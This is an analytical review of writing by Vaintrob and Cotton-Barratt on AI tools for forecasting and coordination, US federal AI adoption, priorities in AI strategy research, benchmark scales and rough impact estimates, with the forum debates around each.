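These results support the modest claim that specialised work can gain several months. They also complicate the timing argument, because the same work gains less time when models improve faster, which is also when each month matters more. Scaffolding that adds eight points saves about nine months when models gain 0.9 points a month, but only four and a half months if they improve twice as fast. Faster progress might not change whether the tools arrive before the dangers that depend on AI, since those dangers would also come sooner.

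Forecasting is a poor test of whether charitable effort can make the difference, because there is a market where it can earn money and no such market for verifying treaties. One founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on a prediction market.

Success on ordinary questions also does not automatically carry over to the ones that matter most here. Officials want to know what would happen if they adopted a policy. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year before Alexander wrote, AI systems did significantly worse on them. Its researchers are now using Freeciv, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. Forecasts of AI itself have been poor too. In the summer of 2026 top forecasters, human and AI, gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium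 Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year, but it solved one within months.

Even a good forecast may change nothing. In July, Alexander asked two systems about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, enforced by checks on data centres. They answered 1 per cent and 2.2 per cent. Alexander, whose own movement was putting money into such a treaty, decided that the systems were not good at this kind of question. That may well be right, but a minister could dismiss an unwelcome forecast about a favourite policy in the same way. *The near term potential of AI forecasting* rounds the impact of today's prediction markets to zero, even though they are accurate.

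### Speeding up AI as a whole

A tool meant to protect people could also bring the danger closer by speeding up AI development. In its appendices, Forethought considers this unlikely for something like automated negotiation, which is far from the core of AI research. Such a tool might speed up AI by attracting investment or slow it down by drawing talented people away from more central work, and Forethought expects the net effect to be very small.

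Tools that automate research are more worrying, since methods that work in one field may spread to another. For these, the appendices propose weighing the benefit of having the tool sooner against what the world could have done with the extra time, but they don't estimate this trade-off for any tool. In the earlier example, a project that brings the tool forward by four months and the danger forward by one just closes the gap, with both arriving in month 23. If it brings the danger forward by two months, there is a month of exposure again, and everyone has lost two months of preparation for every other danger.

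The problem also affects some epistemic tools. A commenter on *AI for AI for Epistemics*, crediting the researcher Steve Byrnes, objected that making AI better at judging what is true also makes it better at research, perhaps to the same degree. The commenter doubted that the trade-off was quite that bad. The trade-off seems least serious for tools that add something other than better reasoning, such as a public record of pundits' predictions, and most serious for automated safety research.

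### When AI builds the tools

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (April 2026) considers how useful early work will be once AI does most of the building. According to the paper, the main obstacle was the quality of the models in 2024 and development effort by 2026, when the authors were confident that existing models could support several very useful tools that nobody had built. This is some evidence that markets leave useful tools unbuilt, though it comes from people who want those tools. Later, anyone with enough computing power may be able to build a strong tool quickly. The hard parts will then be paying for the computation, getting people to trust the right tools, and finding out whether a tool is accurate when nobody can easily check.

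On this view, the work most likely to last is work that extra AI labour can't speed up. For example, researchers can start recording discussions now that would otherwise be lost. Someone could also train models only on text from before a certain date, then test forecasting methods on later events that aren't in the training data. Early users are also valuable because trust takes time to build. But people may come to trust a mediocre tool that keeps recommending itself, and a better one may struggle to displace it. The authors reply that some tool will get the advantage of being first anyway, and they want outsiders to be able to audit the tools.

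That answer works better for forecasting than for philosophy, where people are bad at telling whether an argument has clarified a question or merely satisfied them. Training on their approval could produce a system that is persuasive and wrong, and adopting it early would then make matters worse.

### Thirty per cent or five

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend that "perhaps around 30%" of people in the existential risk field make these applications a focus now. Once the applications are a big deal, they think more than half could reasonably work on related projects. They argue that the area is under-explored, that it lets people direct far more mental work than they could do themselves, and that many people can work on it in parallel, whereas newcomers to politics often compete for the same few ways to have influence. Some people could follow the advice without changing jobs, by documenting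 good work in their own field and redesigning its tasks so that AI can automate them.

Vaintrob called the 30 per cent "just a loose number" and guessed that reaching it would take about five times as many people as were already doing such work, depending on the definition. This implies a starting share of about 6 per cent. By that rough estimate, a commenter on the EA Forum who preferred a figure closer to 5 per cent was recommending hardly any growth.

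The commenter expected markets to supply most epistemic and coordination tools, because politicians and business leaders would like better predictions and companies would pay for help with mergers. The commenter therefore thought the existential risk community should concentrate on automating research into AI safety, governance and strategy. Commercial incentives are weaker there, and the community's own drafts, notes and judgement would be useful for training. Collecting those documents wouldn't take many people, and contractors could build the interfaces.

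The authors' side replied that even if a market for the tools eventually arrives, the aim is to have them sooner, and that the most valuable epistemic and coordination tools may not be the most profitable. They added that the same argument would count against the commenter's own priority, safety research, since whoever is winning the race to build powerful AI has an obvious interest in such research. They also said that much of the useful training data lies outside the community, for instance with international negotiators. The commenter agreed with most of this.

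Startups have since taken up forecasting without much persuasion, which supports the commenter's view. Later events provide little evidence about treaty verification, where the paper's case is stronger. A company has reason to make its product safe enough to sell, but much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on others, so its interest in safety research is weaker than the reply suggests. Neither side offered a calculation to support the figures of 5 or 30.

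### Who took it up

The Future of Life Foundation, which had supported Cotton-Barratt's work, ran a twelve-week fellowship on AI tools for human reasoning from July to October 2025. According to Longterm Wiki, 30 fellows received stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 each and produced more than 25 projects, including fact-checkers, scenario planners and tools for mediating negotiations. One project produced the first AI-written Community Note to win approval, and another used the opinion-mapping tool Polis 2.0 to survey more than a thousand Americans about AI. The note could reach readers because the social network already published such notes, and Vaintrob had favoured improving platforms that people already use to get round the problem of adoption.

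According to the EA Forum page *Possibly naive question*, about 40 people attended a smaller event, a hackathon on AI for epistemics held by the funding platform Manifund and the research-tool company Elicit. Judges assessed nine projects, and three winners shared $10,000. Both the fellowship and the hackathon fit the proposal, but the foundation was supporting one of the paper's authors before publication, so their shared interest may explain the fellowship just as well as the paper's influence does.

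The clearest case of direct influence is one reader who gave up several contract projects in 2025 to work full-time on moving 30 per cent of the field into this area, or on finding out why that would be a mistake. After two months, the reader was still enthusiastic but had found it hard to mobilise people and saw few, if any, existing applications that deserved wholehearted support.

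## Vaintrob's wider AI strategy: government adoption and what to work on first

Several of the proposed tools do little good unless a government uses them, and governments are slow to adopt new software. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, published in April 2025, a few weeks after the paper on AI tools, Vaintrob (2025) argued that the US federal government was falling behind private companies in its use of AI and would probably fall further behind. Vaintrob meant adoption to include more than officials using chatbots. For example, the export control office could run software that watches for violations, and NIST, the standards agency, could quickly test new AI systems as they appear.

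### The gap in 2025

Vaintrob writes that private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to be related to AI, and that the difference was growing. The notes to the piece give shares of about 2 per cent and 0.25 per cent for 2023, which would make the ratio eight to one. In a survey of public-sector technology managers in late 2024, 12 per cent said their organisation had adopted generative AI, whereas more than 28 per cent of US adults used it for work. The Department of Defense accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts, although its share of federal spending on information technology had usually been below half.

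The job listings are the best evidence here, though they measure hiring rather than use. The survey figures compare organisations with individuals, and the managers included people from education and healthcare. The defence figure shows a divide within the government, not between the government and companies.

Vaintrob expected the gap to widen partly because the causes of slow adoption would persist. Agencies are short of technical staff, much of their data is scattered or still on paper, and officials risk more than they gain by trying something new. Security rules also limit which tools agencies can use. The agency that handles much of the government's purchasing reportedly wanted the code editor Cursor but had to pick another product because Cursor's makers weren't planning to seek the necessary federal authorisation.

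The gap can widen even if the government's delay stays the same. If AI becomes twice as capable every year and the government is always a year behind, it has systems at level 1 when companies have level 2, and two years later the levels are 4 and 8. The difference has grown from 1 to 4, but the companies' systems are still twice as capable, so the forecast depends partly on whether differences or ratios matter. Vaintrob accepted that the gap might not widen if AI progress stalled, if adoption became a top national priority, or if the government took more direct control of AI development.

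### Reasons to hurry, and reasons for care

Vaintrob gives three reasons for the government to adopt AI sooner. One is that it may need AI to handle existential risks. If AI speeds up events, an agency working at today's pace may not understand a new danger in time. The agency has to prepare before the danger appears, because training staff and updating old systems take time.

Another reason is that democratic institutions could lose power to whoever uses AI well. Companies could use AI to make more money and lobby more effectively. One well-equipped agency could also take over other agencies' responsibilities, without anyone planning it, because it can handle more work. Microsoft already shows how strong a supplier's position can become. It has about 85 per cent of the market for government office software, and has kept that share even though the Chinese government and others have repeatedly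 hacked its systems.

The remaining reason is that delay makes rushed adoption more likely. For example, a president might order agencies to automate quickly after a serious cyberattack. By then the systems would be more powerful, fewer companies might be selling them, and officials would have had little practice checking them. This argument should appeal even to people who dislike the idea of AI in government, provided they think the government will adopt it eventually.

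Hasty adoption has its own dangers. Whoever controls a government's AI systems could build in behaviour that serves a faction and is hard to remove. Automated military processes could escalate a conflict. Other countries might see American adoption as a threat and automate recklessly in response. Government demand could also attract more investment into AI, leaving less time to prepare for the most dangerous systems.

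For these reasons, Vaintrob declined to argue simply for faster or slower adoption, and nobody controls the rate across the whole government anyway. Some of the recommendations would make adoption both faster and safer. For example, agencies could reuse each other's security approvals, and higher salaries would attract people who can tell a good AI product from a bad one.

Vaintrob also recommends safeguards, but wants them to be few and easy to follow because agencies drop burdensome ones in a crisis. A poor safeguard can do harm. Research on rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms found that officials often couldn't provide the oversight, so the rules made faulty systems look acceptable. Vaintrob favours testing models inside government and keeping qualified staff ready to step in if an automated system fails.

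The third kind of intervention speeds up AI adoption in specific agencies. Vaintrob's list includes NIST, the Treasury, and the State Department, which could use AI to help negotiate and enforce treaties. General advocacy might only persuade agencies to buy weak products labeled "AI".

### If the government fails to keep up

Vaintrob also wanted plans for two bad outcomes. In "state collapse", the federal government still exists but is largely ineffective or easy to subvert. People working on AI risk would then need auditors who can operate without federal support, institutions in countries such as Britain or the Netherlands, and safety rules agreed directly with AI companies. In the other outcome, the government ignores AI for years and then adopts it in a rush. Outsiders could prepare by testing products and forming teams of experts ready to join an agency quickly.

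A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong doubted that preparing outside government would save much time, because officials would still have to approve, buy and learn to use whatever outsiders had built, and those steps cause much of the delay. The objection is strong against ready-made software but weaker against standby teams, because a law already lets agencies borrow outside experts, who can help with the approvals.

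### Willingness or competence

On the EA Forum, Michael Dickens commented that the piece had picked the wrong bottleneck. He argued that good AI regulation was missing because the government was unwilling to pass it, not because it was incompetent. He thought SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, was written competently enough, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

Dickens also expected adoption to weaken regulation. Officials who depended on AI systems would hesitate to restrict them, just as they would hesitate to ban Microsoft Office if it turned out to be dangerous. And government purchases would raise AI companies' revenue, which would bring dangerous AI sooner.

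Vaintrob replied that regulation needs both willingness and competence, and that the government wasn't on track to become competent. A law that makes companies test their models achieves little if nobody in government can tell whether the companies are obeying it. Vaintrob shared the worry about dependence, but thought companies would have even more influence over a government that had no expertise of its own or only one supplier. Private customers and investors provide far more of the companies' money than the government does.

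The reply about revenue is convincing. The reply about dependence works only if expertise comes with adoption, and a government can easily buy AI without hiring anyone who understands it. On willingness, another commenter suggested that people would trust a more competent government to regulate AI. Someone else thought this was probably true but extremely roundabout, since improving the whole government would take a long time and public opinion would lag behind. That seems right, but the objection applies less to Vaintrob's narrower aim of equipping the few agencies that would test AI systems or enforce rules about them.

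Vaintrob said she was dissatisfied with the piece and had never worked out its scope or audience. She hadn't expected policymakers to read it, but hoped that think-tank researchers with more experience of government would develop whatever was correct in it. When another commenter doubted that the subject deserved priority, Vaintrob said she was "definitely not sure" that it did. But after doing the research, she thought some of the White House's 2024 guidance on AI, which had seemed good to her before, seemed harmful. She worried that people concerned about existential risk were welcoming rules that obstructed many uses of AI to stop a few dangerous ones.

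The piece grew out of Vaintrob's work on differential AI development, which she had started to think of as differential "development and diffusion". Adding diffusion revises the March 2025 proposal, in which slow uptake was one obstacle among several. If companies and armies adopt new tools years before regulators do, building the tools sooner could widen the gap that worries her.

### Federal adoption by 2026

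A year later, federal use of AI was growing fast. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think-tank study, counted more than 3,600 uses of AI at 41 agencies in 2025, 69 per cent more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Some of the growth probably reflects clearer reporting rules. Of the projects whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60 per cent were still pilots or had not yet been deployed.

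These figures don't show whether the gap with companies widened, because they leave out the Defense Department and include no comparable figure for companies. In surveys that Vaintrob cited, AI use in workplaces grew by around 70 to 140 per cent a year in 2023 and 2024. Federal growth of 69 per cent is just below that range, but it counts projects rather than people and covers a later year. The forecast remains untested, although civilian agencies clearly increased their number of AI projects.

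The gap between large and small government agencies widened. Large agencies' share of reported AI uses rose from 69 to 76 per cent in a year, and by 2025 they averaged 211 uses each, compared with five at small agencies.

The findings about staff and safeguards are more worrying. According to Brookings, the government advertised 318 technical jobs that called for AI skills in 2024, but only 160 full-time jobs requiring AI expertise from the start of 2025 to the following spring. Contractors had worked on 72 per cent of the fully deployed projects for which agencies gave details. More than 85 per cent of deployed "high-impact" projects, whose output is the main basis for an important decision, lacked some of the required information about how the agency manages the risks. Agencies were adopting more AI while hiring fewer people who could oversee it, which is close to the hasty adoption that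 Vaintrob warned about. This also strengthens Dickens's point about dependence, since Vaintrob's answer relied on the government having its own expertise.

However, the government has been willing to confront at least one supplier it depends on. The Pentagon reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, but it also designated the company a "supply chain risk" in a public dispute involving surveillance and the use of autonomous AI in war.

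### Which big change comes first

Vaintrob's later posts are mostly about priorities. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), which Vaintrob posted on the EA Forum in January 2026, discusses which large change AI will bring first and whether anyone can alter the order.

It compares three possible paths. In a silent intelligence explosion, AI changes little until a breakthrough lets AI systems improve AI very quickly, and superintelligence arrives in a world much like today's. In a turbocharged economy, AI agents first bring rapid growth and mass redundancies, and governments may struggle to keep up. On the "epistemics first" path, AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before the more dramatic changes arrive. The right preparation depends on the path. Automating safety research is especially important on the silent path, while on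 the epistemics-first path it would be a mistake to plan around the way institutions deliberate now.

The article's main argument is that people should pay more attention to early changes, because those changes determine how well the world can handle later ones. Early changes are also easier to predict, and only people alive before they happen can prepare for them. This supports the March 2025 proposal and makes it more ambitious. Its original aim was to get particular tools some months sooner, but Forethought now suggests that speeding up such tools might move the world off the silent path altogether. As with any single tool, that could work only if the two arrival dates were already close together.

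The article also argues that a technology can matter without everyone using it directly, as satellite data does when it improves weather forecasts, and that some tools can spread inside products people already have, as spam filters did. This makes adoption look easier for forecasting and fact-checking tools, but it helps much less with treaty verification, which governments would have to accept knowingly.

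A reader of the newsletter version, Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, proposed AI agents that negotiate, sign contracts and trade on people's behalf as another candidate. If that went badly, most economic activity could take place between agents, without people benefiting from it or overseeing it. Including them also makes the paths harder to separate, since negotiating agents would change both the economy and how people coordinate.

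### Questions that can wait

In *Which questions can't we punt?* (February 2026), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt use similar reasoning to decide which questions in AI strategy research can't be left for later, or "punted". They argue that AI will at some point increase the world's capacity for such research a hundredfold, and that most of today's work on questions nobody needs to answer before then will have added very little. They roughly guess that this will happen in five years, though it could take anywhere from one and a half to fifteen. They would therefore leave the question of how to divide up the galaxies for later, but work now on which of society's checks and balances will fail once AI plays a large role, because people will have to repair them beforehand.

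A commenter objected that nobody knows which questions AI will answer in time. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI does more than a hundred times as much work on a topic before anyone needs the results, and that otherwise it adds nothing. Work on the topic today is then worth about half as much as it would be with no prospect of AI help (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.5). At 90 per cent, it is worth about a tenth. The best topic in one category may easily be more than twice as good as the best in another, so a 50 per cent chance is a reason to give a topic less weight but not enough to rule it out.

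Cotton-Barratt agreed with the mathematics but thought the chance could often exceed 90 per cent. He argued that people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that the world would have far more capacity for thinking about space by the time anyone went to the moon. The commenter remained doubtful, because AI might become good at engineering long before it becomes good at philosophy, outsiders might not have access to the best systems, and new ideas need time to win support.

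The commenter's version seems the better guide. The post recommends a small amount of work on postponed questions in case the authors are wrong, but the commenter's calculations suggest doing rather more. Another commenter pointed out that the argument applies to thinking, which AI may soon make easy, and much less to preparations with long lead times, such as defences against pandemics.

The post supports the March 2025 proposal by making an exception for work that brings forward AI help with strategy research. But Cotton-Barratt's reply also relied on the expectation that somebody will build tools for strategic understanding fairly early, because they are obvious and people will want them. That expectation weakens the case for a special effort to build them, since the only benefit would be having them a few months sooner.

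### Benchmarks and rough estimates

Two other posts are about the numbers people use when setting priorities. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (February 2026), Vaintrob argues that most AI benchmarks can roughly rank models but can't measure how fast AI is improving. A typical score is the percentage of tasks a model completes from a mixed collection, so equal rises may represent very different amounts of progress. FrontierMath, for example, consisted of 300 difficult mathematics problems. A model that gains 20 percentage points has solved 60 more of them, but perhaps only because it learned one skill that all 60 required. Vaintrob trusts natural units more, such as how much faster people finish a job with AI. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, another forum post, reaches the same conclusion.

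A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* asked why people shouldn't extend a trend that has been straight so far, even if the scale is warped. This is a fair challenge. The line may still predict next year's score, though it won't show how much more the model can do.

The problem affects some of the evidence for specialised tools. Dividing a forecasting system's lead in points by the points models gain each month converts the lead to months, but the result is reliable only if a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale. The compute-equivalent gain avoids this problem by comparing models at equal scores, so stretching the scale wouldn't change it as long as the scores stayed in the same order.

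Vaintrob's August 2025 guide, listed as "ITN 201" on the forum profile Lizka, covers rough estimates of the value of working on a problem, made by multiplying its importance, tractability (how much progress extra resources would buy) and neglectedness (how little others have invested). Vaintrob shows how redrawing a problem's boundaries can inflate the result. For example, an estimator might redefine a project to vaccinate 100 people so that it includes another 100,000 in a war zone who are extremely hard to reach. The problem is now about 1,000 times as important. By a common rule of thumb, most problems are within a factor of 100 of each other in tractability, so the estimator divides tractability by 100 at most. The project then looks ten times better, although the money still goes to the same 100 people.

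Another mistake is to count all the benefits of a field but only the work done under its name. An estimate for "improving institutional decision-making" might include every benefit of more sensible institutions but leave out the people already trying to improve them under another label.

The March 2025 proposal is vulnerable to both mistakes. Better forecasting and coordination could have enormous benefits, but the people who would build the tools can achieve only some of them, and a count of those people may leave out commercial startups working on the same thing. Vaintrob advises defining problems narrowly or estimating the effects of a specific project. For the proposal, that would mean estimating the value of, for example, a particular treaty-verification tool before deciding how many people should work in the whole area.

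In July 2025 Vaintrob also posted "A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare", which got more votes than any later post on the profile. The guide to estimates, published a month after the review, says that estimates about animal suffering in a world with very advanced AI need care. The number of animals could be astronomical and few people work on the problem, so a rough estimate will make work on it look like an excellent use of money, even though people today may be able to influence only a tiny part of it.
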